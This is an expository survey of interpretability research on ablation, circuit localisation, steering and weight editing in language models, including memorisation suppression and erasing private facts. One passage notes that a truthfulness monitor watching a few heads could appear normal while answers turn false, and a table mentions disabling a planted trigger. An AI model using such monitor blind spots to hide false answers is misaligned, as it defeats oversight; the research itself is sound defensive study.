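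The choice of replacement values matters much more when an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces everything else. Oskin found that the components selected by direct contribution preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when the rest were replaced with zeros, but in only 3% when the rest were replaced with values from other inputs. Using zeros overstates how well the kept components preserve the prediction, because it also removes the contributions that oppose the answer.

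### Optimal ablation

If zeros exaggerate a component's importance, experimenters need a different replacement value. To choose one, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, first distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes the information the component carried about the current prompt, which is the loss the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. A value from a question about Sweden might make the model treat a question about France as one about Sweden, and a value that never occurred in training might make later components behave erratically.

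Their remedy is to replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. In their notation, the constant is

*a*\* is the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(output on *x* with the component fixed at *a*, normal output on *x*) over prompts *x* from the task.

The loss *L*, such as the KL divergence, measures how far the altered output is from the normal one. Li and Janson can't calculate *a*\* directly, so they start from the component's average value on the task and improve it by gradient descent, keeping the rest of the model unchanged.

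The optimal constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. On average, it does no more damage than any other replacement that ignores the prompt. A randomly drawn replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture can't do less damage on average than the best constant in it. If zeroing does more damage than the optimal constant, the excess must come from spoofing.

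That excess can be large. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation for the median component was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. So zeroing typically overstated how much the model relied on a component's information by a factor of about nine on this task.

Optimal ablation would probably show Yavuz's 12 capital neurons to be almost irrelevant, since setting them to their average values already preserves the margin. That result would be correct about how much information the neurons carry about the question, but it would miss that the model still needs their output, because the constant used to replace that output continues to supply it.

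Li and Janson acknowledge that the method may not remove all spoofing, since every value a component could take might convey something to the rest of the model. The constant also has to be fitted separately for each task. Because the method uses the least harmful replacement, it measures importance cautiously but is poorly suited to making an answer flip.

### Components chosen for a different task

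Removing random components is a weak control, because most components do little on any given prompt. A stronger control removes components that matter for some other task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this test on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of the examples.

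When the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, zeroing a task's circuit usually hurt performance more than the normal control, which was zeroing a random set with the same number of each type. But zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than zeroing another task's circuit. With a second method of estimating effects, the gap was 5.4 points.

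The circuits were so interchangeable because they shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those components were feed-forward blocks. An experimenter who tested only addition could easily conclude that these blocks are where the model adds, though they matter just as much for science questions.

The results for neurons were much more specific to the task, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points under the two methods. However, a task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons selected as important on a typical single example.

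Surprisingly, changing the selection method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For heads and blocks, the circuits that the two methods selected for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of members in both circuits divided by the number in either). The circuits that the first method selected for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### How the search budget and the prompts change the conclusion

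Even when the comparison is fair, the result can depend on how many components the experimenter lets the search use. Code models tend to write Python when nobody has specified a language. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, asked whether a small group of components produces this preference and whether changing the group could redirect the model to Rust, C# or PHP.

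The main prompts end with a tag that names a programming language, so the next token should be a word that opens a function in that language. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the total probability of a few words typical of the target language minus the total for words typical of Python. The components are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks.

For each combination of model and language, Kumar and colleagues proceeded as follows:

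1. They mean-ablated each component on the target-language prompt and kept the 12 or 40 whose ablation lowered the score most.
2. They patched the kept components' activations into the matching Python prompt, one component at a time, and ranked them by how far each moved the score.
3. They added components in that order until the group achieved 90% of the effect of patching all the kept ones.
4. They compared the resulting group with 30 random groups of the same size and corrected for the number of tests.

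The next table shows how often each intervention worked. Steering here means adding the average difference between a component's activations on target-language and Python prompts, multiplied by a chosen strength.

| Outcome | Base models, budget 12 | Base models, budget 40 | Instruction-tuned models, budget 12 | Naturally occurring code, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group beats random groups and favours the target language | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
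| Patching makes a Python prompt favour the target language | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Steering makes the top token a target-language word | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 10 |

A researcher with a budget of 12 would probably report that the preference has no specific location, but with a budget of 40 could report a specific location in 6 of 15 cases. Only one case, CodeLlama-7B on Rust, passed at both budgets.

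A group of components can pass the test without controlling the preference. Four of the six groups found with a budget of 40 moved the score by less than 0.07, while the gap between Python and target-language prompts was about 1.6. The other two had large effects. One moved the score by 0.61, but it contained 39 of the 40 components available, too many to count as a compact circuit. The best evidence for a small location is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on PHP, where four components moved the score by 1.25.

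The comparison also somewhat favours the selected groups, because the procedure chose them for their patching effects, while the random groups went through no such search. Running the full search on a random pool of 40 components would show how much of the advantage comes from searching.

The failure on natural code has a simpler explanation. These prompts came from real programs and ended wherever the programs did, often at a point where the model wouldn't write a word that reveals the language. The gap between the two kinds of prompt fell from about 1.6 to at most 0.012, so there was almost no preference left to locate. The result shows that a circuit found on constructed prompts may not explain what the model does with ordinary code, but it doesn't show that the preference is spread across the model.

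Five groups passed the significance test but moved the score in the wrong direction, toward Python. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to failed searches, because in each case the procedure had found no compact group and returned every candidate. Returning every candidate is a useful warning sign but not a reliable one, since the largest effect in the right direction, 1.27 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Rust, also came from a search that returned all 12 candidates.

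### What patching and steering did to the code

Patching and steering are stronger tests than removal because they are meant to produce a particular new behaviour. Patching reversed the preference in two of the 45 cases on constructed prompts. Both were in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where the score rose from −0.91 to 0.50 for PHP and from −0.99 to 0.50 for Rust. The next closest case reached only −0.14, and all the others stayed below −0.6.

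Steering changed the top token in nine of the 45 cases. Three of these needed a strength of only 1, but four needed a strength of at least 4, where the generated text became repetitive. Steering could also affect unrelated tasks. When Kumar and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B toward C# at a strength of 4 or more, they counted 126 to 128 C# markers on control prompts that should have produced none (an English-to-French translation and a Python completion).

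In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the largest strength that passed such controls was 8 for Rust, 4 for PHP and 0 for C#. A rise in the score is therefore weak evidence of control over the language. The score can rise because Python words became less likely, even if the model never chooses a target-language word, or because the model now writes C# everywhere.

### Equally good edits at random places

A further problem with steering is that an edit at a random place may fail only because the experimenter chose a bad direction or strength for the change. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) therefore compared the best edit they could find at each place.

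Wang and Veitch repeated a well-known experiment on truthfulness with Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. The original method trains a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate. It steers those heads in the direction that separates true from false. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative, and it worked much better than steering 16 random heads (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). By the standards of the field, truthfulness appeared to be located in the selected heads.

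They then replaced the simple steering direction with one that they trained. The training data were pairs of true and false answers to the same question, and the objective was to make the true answer more likely relative to the false one. At each edited layer, the edit adds

(**a** · **o**) × *W***b**

to the residual stream. Here **o** contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and *W* is the layer's output matrix. Training chooses the vectors **a** and **b**. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch allowed **b** to be nonzero only in those heads' coordinates.

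At the 16 selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as the same kind of training applied to all heads. Trained edits at 16 random heads were often just as good, including at the same random heads where simple steering had failed, so the success at the selected heads is weak evidence that they are special. Their earlier advantage seems to have come from how the experimenters chose the steering direction. They used the same activations to choose both the heads and the direction, which naturally gave good directions at the selected heads.

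Editing sixteen heads might be enough to make a model do almost anything, so Wang and Veitch also tried single heads. They picked 24 at random, and in five of them a trained edit was as effective as training the whole model. None of the five had activations that separated true from false answers especially well. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work as well, though with a sample this small the true number could easily be half or twice that. Location still matters to some extent, since edits to the other 19 heads were less effective.

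This result may not carry over to removal, for two reasons. First, a trained edit can write new information into the stream, whereas zeroing a component can only take its output away. An edit can therefore work at a head that didn't previously carry the signal. Second, only **b** is restricted to the chosen head. The strength of the edit, **a** · **o**, can depend on every head in the layer, so an edit at a random head may work partly because it uses information from the other 31.

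Neither point justifies the original inference about truthfulness, which relied on the success of an edit. However, the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to give true answers a higher probability than false ones. They may therefore have some special connection to the model's ability to tell true answers from false ones, even though editing them isn't an especially good way to change what it says.

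### Where a fact appears and where to edit it

An earlier study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar mismatch for facts. It compared the results of causal tracing, a method for finding where a model carries a fact, with the success of weight edits at different layers. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer answer correctly. It then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

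The edits came from ROME, a method that changes the output weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's designers chose which layer to edit based on average tracing results. If that reasoning is right, an edit to a given fact should work best at the layers where tracing locates that fact.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results predict how well edits work, using 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13).

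Tracing explained little of the variation in editing success, even in tests that left it more to explain. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so its success hardly varied among the others. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when they trained the model to give the right answer to the same noisy prompts that tracing uses, a goal of little practical interest.

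Their tentative explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathered at others. A fact may be present at layers 16 to 20 and still be easy to change at layer 6. Tracing would then correctly show where the model carries the fact but would not help in choosing where to change it.

Tracing results also depend on how the experimenter hides the subject. When Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead of adding noise, the localization in GPT-2-XL became much sharper. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise the best group of five layers recovered only 20.2%. It isn't clear whether this sharper localization would be a better guide to editing. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by zeroing representations, so the noise alone probably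 doesn't explain the mismatch.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for using localisation more selectively. It reports that edits were more robust when they targeted the components from which the model retrieves a fact than when they targeted components with large direct effects on the logits, which mostly turn a retrieved fact into the required output. On this view, Hase and colleagues showed only that one kind of localisation is a poor guide to editing.

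### What a flip still proves

A flip is still meaningful despite these results. If zeroing 12 neurons changes an answer and nothing else differed between the runs, the zeroing caused the change. Yavuz's capital neurons also affected the margin, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they store knowledge about Paris.

An edit can also be useful even if 200 others would work too. Someone who wants a model to stop giving a certain answer only needs an edit that works and does little harm elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues' four-component PHP group would be useful for this purpose even if another group could do the same.

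Uniqueness matters for other purposes, such as monitoring. Suppose a developer checks whether a model is being truthful by watching 16 heads. If changes at hundreds of other heads can alter its truthfulness, the 16 could look normal while the answers became false. Wang and Veitch make this point, and it applies equally to a safety measure that relies on disabling the one place where a dangerous ability is supposed to be.

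Two findings suggest that a behaviour can be located in more than one place. Yavuz found non-overlapping sets of neurons that could each flip the same answer, and backup attention heads can take over when others are removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for cases like these, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. It argues that researchers can then find many incompatible explanations that all fit their experiments.

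### The controls a sound claim needs

The right control depends on the claim. To show that a set of components matters more than others, the experimenter should compare it with many random sets of the same size, type and layers. *State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing* (2026) compared 12 selected heads with 60 such sets. The selected heads lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, and the most harmful random set lowered it by 1.5. If the selected heads were no different from the others, they would have the largest effect of the 61 sets only 1.6% of the time.

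A control experiment should also report how much more damage comes from removing the selected units than from removing random ones. In the study of grammatical agreement, mean-ablating the selected units lowered performance by 7.9%, while doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8%. Most of the damage was therefore not specific to the selected units.

Experimenters who test many settings must also correct for the number of tests. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 54%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging study that showed this problem by detecting apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper recommends also running the whole analysis on a network with random weights. If the method returns a convincing circuit there, the circuit it found in the trained model isn't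 good evidence of a learned mechanism.

To show that the components carry the content of a question, researchers need to replace their values with values from similar questions that have different answers. This should change the model's answer more than using values from questions with the same answer. Editing components selected for other tasks should also do much less damage. If the effect appears only when the values are set to zero, the components may be supplying a constant that the model needs for almost everything.

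A claim that a behaviour has a compact location should come with results for several budgets, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, and should hold on prompts that the search never used, including ordinary text. The experimenter should also check that the set contains no unnecessary components. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers a formal test for this, which compares the damage from removing one connection in the proposed circuit with the damage from removing a randomly added connection from an enlarged version of the circuit. A connection that matters no more than the random ones probably doesn't belong. The paper also tests whether the circuit alone performs as well as the full model, and whether the rest of the model still tracks the full model's performance once the circuit is removed.

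The claim that a behaviour is located in only one place is the hardest to support. The experimenter has to search for other sets of components that work as hard as they searched for the original set, for instance by excluding the original components and running the search again. For edits that add or change information, the experimenter has to train the best edit at other places too. One good alternative refutes the claim, but failing to find any supports it only as far as the search was thorough.

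## Behavioural tests: does removal produce the wanted answer and spare the rest?

A developer who wants to change what a model writes cares about the text it writes after the removal and whether its other answers stay the same, but may not care whether other components could also have produced the old answer. A flipped token is weak evidence about either the new text or the other answers.

Removing components makes the old answer less likely, and the model then gives whichever alternative is most likely. Suppose a model recites a real person's phone number, and zeroing a few neurons means the correct next digit is no longer the most likely token. The most likely token is then probably another digit, so the model will write a different number, perhaps someone else's, instead of declining to answer.

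The old answer can also return a few words later. The model chooses each token with the question still in its context, so after writing "The" instead of "Scar", it can still continue with "The killer is Scar". A removal made only at the last position of the prompt does not apply at later positions. A weight edit still applies, but neurons chosen for the first token may have little effect on later ones, since Oskin's sufficient sets for different predictions had few neurons in common.

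Sampling makes the old token even more likely to return. If it is no longer the most likely token but keeps a probability of 0.2, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 15 sampled answers will start with it.

Side effects also depend on margins. A neuron that contributes 1.0 to the margin of "Scar" may contribute just as much to hundreds of correct answers on other subjects. If no other component reacts, removing the neuron flips only the model's least secure answers, those with margins below 1.0. Oskin's specificity measure would hardly register this damage.

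### When the margin and the text disagree

Even a large fall in the margin doesn't guarantee that the model will generate different text. In an exploratory study posted on a forum in 2026, adding a direction to a model's activations lowered a margin from +25.1 to −0.2, yet 9 of the 15 answers the model generated kept their original character.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a margin of −0.2 is nearly a tie and a mixture of old and new answers is roughly what one would expect. A fall of 25 logits does not prove that the behaviour changed. Fifteen answers are also too few for a precise estimate. More generally, margins and text can differ because a margin compares only the alternatives the experimenter named, while a model that writes freely can begin in many other ways and still arrive at either one.

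### Learning which components to remove

To spare other answers, an experimenter needs to know how much each component matters to the target answers compared with the rest. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimate this with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For a given input, it works as follows:

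1. Choose a random 5 or 10% of the components, set their weights to zero, and record the margin of the correct answer over its strongest rival.
2. Repeat this for tens of thousands of other random subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components remained.

The fitted model is

predicted margin = constant + sum of the coefficients of the remaining components.

A component's coefficient therefore estimates how far the margin falls when that component is removed. It averages over many runs in which other components are missing too, whereas a single-removal test leaves the rest of the model intact. This helps to predict the effects of large removals. Shah and colleagues tested COAR on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors applied across the image). On new random subsets containing 5% of the filters, COAR's predictions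 had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured margins, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the filters' separate effects.

COAR still assumes that components' effects add up, so it can miss backup components. If each run removes 5% of the components, a backup is present in about 95% of the runs that remove the main component, so both could easily get small coefficients.

To turn the coefficients into an edit, Shah and colleagues compute them for a few target examples, where the model should change, and a few reference examples, where it should not. Each component then gets a score:

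score = (average coefficient on target examples − average coefficient on reference examples) ÷ standard error of the difference.

Each component's score is the statistic from a two-sample t-test. Removing the components with the highest scores should lower the margin on the target examples and have little effect on the reference examples. Removing those with the lowest scores should raise the margin on the target examples. The experimenter chooses how many components to remove, for instance by trying several numbers on held-out data.

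| Goal | Components removed | Effect on the target | Effect on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one misclassified photo | 3 | "Keyboard" becomes "ballpoint pen" | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | Accuracy on the class falls from 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the group of face photos that the model handles worst | 26 | Accuracy on the group rises from 47% to 85% | Overall accuracy falls by 5% |
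| Disable a planted trigger that makes the model answer "airplane" | 25 | Accuracy on images with the trigger rises from 37% to 84% | Accuracy on other images changes by at most 1% |
| Ignore misleading words added to a picture | 300 | Accuracy on such pictures rises from 51% to 89% | Accuracy on other pictures maintained |

The first row shows that removal can produce a wanted answer. Some filters were suppressing the correct label, so removing them made that label the model's output. When Shah and colleagues used this method to correct each of the model's errors on a standard test set, one at a time, the median loss of overall accuracy was at most 0.2%.

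All these edits were on image models, including CLIP (last row), which matches pictures to written labels but doesn't generate text. For language models, Shah and colleagues tested only whether COAR can predict the effects of ablation, using GPT-2 on simple stories and Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions. An image classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, so changing the top label changes the entire output, and no later token can restore the old answer. The edits are therefore good evidence that small removals can be selective, but weak evidence that removal can edit the text a model generates. Shah and colleagues also consider ablation unlikely to be the most effective way to edit a model.

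### Redirecting a neuron instead of deleting it

If no other component reacts, deleting a neuron can lower a margin only by the amount the neuron contributes, but changing what the neuron writes has no such limit. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this second kind of edit to stop models from reproducing passages of their training data. The edit leaves the neuron's activation alone and changes its write column, which the paper calls the "output vector".

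For each passage, they first look for neurons that strongly affect the token at which the recitation begins. They select up to five feed-forward layers and five or ten neurons in each, then keep only neurons whose write columns rank that token among the 50 most promoted or 50 most suppressed in the vocabulary. With five neurons per layer, this leaves an average of about three per passage. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, each kept neuron then gets the new column

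new column = old column + [(wanted value − old value) ÷ squared length of **u**] × **u**.

Here **u** is the readout vector of a substitute token, and "value" means the column's dot product with **u**. This is the smallest change to the column that produces the wanted value, which is 100 times the column's dot product with the readout vector of the memorised token.

Suppose a neuron adds 0.3 to the logit of the memorised token and nothing to that of the runner-up, which trails by 4. Zeroing the neuron reduces the margin to 3.7. With the edit instead, the same activation adds 30 to the runner-up's logit (ignoring the final normalisation), making it the top token by a wide margin. Hakimi and colleagues also argue that one write column supports many different tokens, so deleting it removes all of that support, while the edit changes the column in only one direction. Both arguments favour redirection,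 but the first implies that the edit is a far stronger intervention than deletion.

They collected 6,831 sequences from the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model, and tried three substitutes for the memorised token (a token that ends the text, a redaction marker and the runner-up token). A fourth version only made the memorised token less likely. The next table shows the results from June. Perplexity before editing was 15.5.

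| Intervention | Neurons per layer | Sequences suppressed | Median rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the end-of-text token | Up to 10 | 87.9% | 0.88 |
| Promote the end-of-text token | Up to 5 | 85.7% | 0.41 |
| Promote the runner-up | Up to 5 | 81.5% | 0.13 |
| Push the memorised token down | Up to 5 | 60.5% | 0.03 |
| Promote a redaction marker | Up to 5 | 31.7% | 0.02 |
| Zero the same neurons | Up to 5 | 31.3% | 0.00 |

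Editing the selected neurons to promote the end-of-text token suppressed 85.7% of sequences, while zeroing the same neurons suppressed 31.3%. The choice of neurons also mattered, since applying the edit to random ones succeeded in only 0.8% of cases. But zeroing was at a disadvantage, because the selected neurons could include some that made the memorised token less likely.

The percentages exclude sequences for which no neuron passed the selection, so the best result covers about 83% of all 6,831 sequences. Some edits also raised perplexity far more than the median. With up to ten neurons per layer, 1.8% of the end-of-text edits raised it by more than 100, and the worst raised it by 15 billion. Promoting the runner-up with up to five neurons per layer never raised perplexity by more than 52.3, so Hakimi and colleagues recommended that version.

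### What changed when the test was stricter

A revised version of the same paper greatly weakens the 87.9% claim. Hakimi and colleagues had identified memorised sequences by giving the model the true text up to each token and checking whether it predicted the next one. When they let the model write freely from the opening words, it closely reproduced only 634 of the 6,831 sequences, or 9.3%. The June test counted an edit as successful if the model's text changed enough from what it wrote before the edit. For most sequences, then, the edit changed text that wasn't a recitation.

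The revision uses only the 634 real recitations and a harder test. For each recitation, the model generates 21 continuations: one by greedy decoding, five by beam search (which follows several likely continuations at once) and 15 by sampling. A passage counts as recoverable if any of the 21 closely matches the original. The edits are weaker, with a factor of 20 instead of 100, and use a new formula meant to change one token's score without changing the others.

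The table compares zeroing with pushing the memorised tokens down. The "several points" versions apply up to five changes per passage, aimed at more than one token of the recitation. The last column shows how often the model lost a correct prediction of the same tokens in other texts.

| Intervention | Recited under greedy decoding | Recited in at least one of 21 attempts | Correct predictions lost elsewhere |
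|---|---|---|---|
| Zero neurons for one point | 68.6% | 86.9% | 1.7% |
| Edit the same neurons | 41.0% | 63.6% | 7.1% |
| Zero neurons for several points | 49.8% | 71.9% | 4.7% |
| Edit neurons for several points | 14.5% | 24.5% | 19.3% |

Redirection still works much better than zeroing here. Redirecting at a single point made 36% of passages unrecoverable, compared with 13% for zeroing. The end-of-text version, which had produced the 2.7-fold advantage in June, made only 20% unrecoverable. The advantage also varies between models. In OLMo-1B, redirection at a single point was no better than zeroing, with 98.5% of passages still recoverable after redirection and 97.6% after zeroing.

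Testing only with greedy decoding would have made the edits look much safer. After editing at one point, about 23% of the passages no longer appeared under greedy decoding but did appear in at least one of the other 20 attempts.

The last column shows the harm a strong edit does elsewhere. If the recitation contains the word "acknowledged", making that word less likely also hurts predictions in sentences where it belongs. When up to 20 changes were allowed per passage, only 1 of 100 tested passages remained recoverable, but the model lost 53.3% of its correct predictions of the same tokens elsewhere. Tests on general text barely showed this loss, and accuracy on three question sets fell by less than one percentage point.

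This damage is hard to avoid because OLMo-7B has 50,304 readout vectors but a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so a change to a write column can't change one token's score without changing others. When Hakimi and colleagues aimed the edits at rare tokens, the loss elsewhere was 0.9%, but the edits achieved only 9% of the requested change and suppressed recitation poorly.

The model also doesn't always write something useful after an edit stops a recitation. When edits for several points promoted the end-of-text token, 90% of the outputs ended within 20 tokens. When they promoted the runner-up token, 9% of the outputs repeated a single token at least ten times.

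### Neurons and learned features for erasing private facts

Many facts depend on the same neurons, so researchers have looked for units more specific to one fact. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Each pattern is called a feature and usually involves many neurons.

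Chen and colleagues found that removing the single most active feature during a run lowered the probability of a correct answer by about 60% in the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, roughly three times as much as removing a single neuron. This comparison somewhat favours features, since one feature can span many neurons. To remove a feature, they also replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so some of the fall may come from information the autoencoder failed to capture.

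The researchers then tested permanent erasure with invented private facts, such as a fictional person's Social Security number. They wrote 1,500 facts with six phrasings each, trained the models on them, and tried to erase the facts by changing feed-forward weights. The neuron method zeroes the write columns of neurons linked to the facts. Their own method, FeatureErase, finds features linked to the facts and uses the autoencoder to trace which neurons make up each feature. It then zeroes output weights of the neurons that contribute strongly.

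| Result after erasure | 2B, features | 2B, neurons | 9B, features | 9B, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to give the private fact | 81% | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| Fails when the question is rephrased | 77% | 25% | 67% | 20% |
| Answers unrelated questions correctly | 60% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Change in perplexity | 13% | 37% | 8% | 23% |

FeatureErase did better than the neuron method on every measure, and by the most on rephrased questions. Models edited with the neuron method still gave the private fact in response to 75 to 80% of those questions. But models edited with FeatureErase got 35 to 40% of unrelated questions wrong, so the method did not spare the rest of their knowledge.

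Strangely, the neuron edit seems to have damaged unrelated facts more reliably than it did rephrased versions of the facts it targeted. This is possibly because the models had just been trained on the private facts in several phrasings, which may have made those facts unusually hard to remove. Facts that a model picked up gradually from ordinary text might behave differently. The measure also counts any wrong answer as a success, so a model that writes a random number or is too damaged to answer scores as well as one that declines.

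It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from using features as the unit. Chen and colleagues describe FeatureErase as zeroing individual weights, which would be finer than deleting neurons, but their printed formula sets whole columns to zero. Read literally, the formula means that both methods delete neurons and differ only in which ones and how many. Comparing the methods at the same number of zeroed weights would show whether using features is a better way to find the right neurons.

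### Heads that affect the choice between memory and prompt

Another kind of edit is meant to shift a model between two answers it could already give. For example, after "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", a model can copy "Indonesian" from the prompt or recall "English".

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested claims from three earlier studies of this choice. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) identified heads in Pythia-1.4B that favour one answer or the other on questions about capital cities. Ortu and colleagues (2024) strengthened a few heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, which raised the share of remembered answers to about 50%. They thought these heads suppress the false statement. McDougall and colleagues (2024) studied one of the same heads in GPT-2 and concluded that it suppresses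 copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true.

Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention weight that selected heads place on the false word when the model is about to answer. These heads lower the logit of the word they attend to, so stronger attention to the false word should lower its logit further. The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the remembered fact on 10,000 prompts.

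| Multiplier | Remembered fact given |
|---|---|
| 0 (attention to the false word removed) | 0.7% |
| 1 (no change) | 4.1% |
| 2 | 13.8% |
| 5 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

Removing these heads makes the model copy more, so getting the fact requires strengthening them instead. Strengthening them too much makes the model write neither the fact nor the false word. Strengthening random heads in the same layers by up to ten times mostly left the false answer unchanged.

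To find out what the heads suppress, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement with the true one and strengthened the heads. GPT-2's correct answers fell below 90% at a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. Pythia-6.9B's also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Strengthening the heads should have done no harm if they acted only against falsehoods, so this is good evidence that they suppress copying in general. An edit that makes a model resist false statements in its prompt could therefore also make it ignore true ones, which is a serious problem if users supply documents for it to rely on.

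Much of the apparent recall in GPT-2 was copying too. In 62% of its prompts, the subject's name contained the right answer. At a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the fact on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On those others, it gave neither answer 45% of the time. Pythia-6.9B depended less on hints in the name. On its prompts without such hints, the intervention raised the share of remembered facts from about 30% to about 40%.

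Whether the same heads serve other topics depends on the model. In GPT-2, the main heads contributed different amounts for places, languages and other types of answer, but each consistently favoured either the fact or the false word. In Pythia-6.9B, several heads had large effects on some types of answer and almost none on others. Two heads even favoured the false word for some types and the fact for others. Their average contributions to the gap were 0.00 and 0.03 logits, so a search over all topics together would have missed them.

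Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but two models from different families are too few to establish this. They measured how much the heads contribute on each topic, but did not strengthen them separately by topic. An edit tuned on questions about languages might therefore do little for questions about organisations, or even push the model toward the false answer on them.

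## Stress tests: whether a localised edit lasts

An edit that gives the wanted answer when first tested can still fail later. It may fail when a user rewords the question, puts other text before it, or asks a related question that leads the model back to the old fact. It may also fail after a developer makes thousands more edits or trains the model further. An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another.

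| Kind of durability | Test | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Across prompts | Reword the question or put other text before it | Mostly rewritten weights |
| Across related facts | Ask questions whose answers depend on the edited fact | Rewritten weights and steering |
| Under further edits | Make more edits, then test the earlier ones again | Rewritten weights |
| Under further training | Train the model on more text, then ask again | Both removal and rewriting, but the evidence is thin |

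Most of the evidence comes from methods that insert a new fact by rewriting weights, so it applies to removal only indirectly. The direct evidence on removal concerns reworded prompts, and it is mixed. Yavuz's neuron groups kept their order of importance when the questions were reworded, but after Chen and colleagues zeroed neurons, their models still revealed private facts in response to most rephrased questions.

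### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Hase and colleagues later tested. It treats the output matrix *W* of one feed-forward block as a lookup table. The columns of *W* are the neurons' write columns. If *k* is the list of the neurons' activations, called the key, the block adds *Wk*, called the value, to the stream. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

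1. It runs the model on "Space Needle" after a set of random opening texts and averages the neurons' activations at the last token of the name. This gives the key *k*\*.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block writes it at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes *W* so that the key *k*\* now produces the value *v*\*.

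The new matrix is

*W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ ÷ (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

The matrix *C* records which neurons tend to be active together on Wikipedia text, and using it reduces the edit's effect on other keys. The formula moves every write column in the same direction, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, but by different amounts. ROME therefore edits only one layer but can change every write column in it, whereas deleting a neuron changes only one column.

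Such an edit can affect other facts. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of 2 and 1 on "Space Needle", and ignore *C*. ROME then adds 0.4 of the wanted change in output to the first column and 0.2 to the second, which gives the full change because 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. For another subject with activations 0 and 3, the output moves by 0.6 of the same change, an unintended effect of the edit. For a subject with activations −1 and 2, the two effects cancel and the output stays the same.

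Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 question-answering records in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions and 88.1% of paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at 24.2%, but Meng and colleagues warn that this measure isn't sensitive to damage, because a random unrelated question is rarely close to the edited fact.

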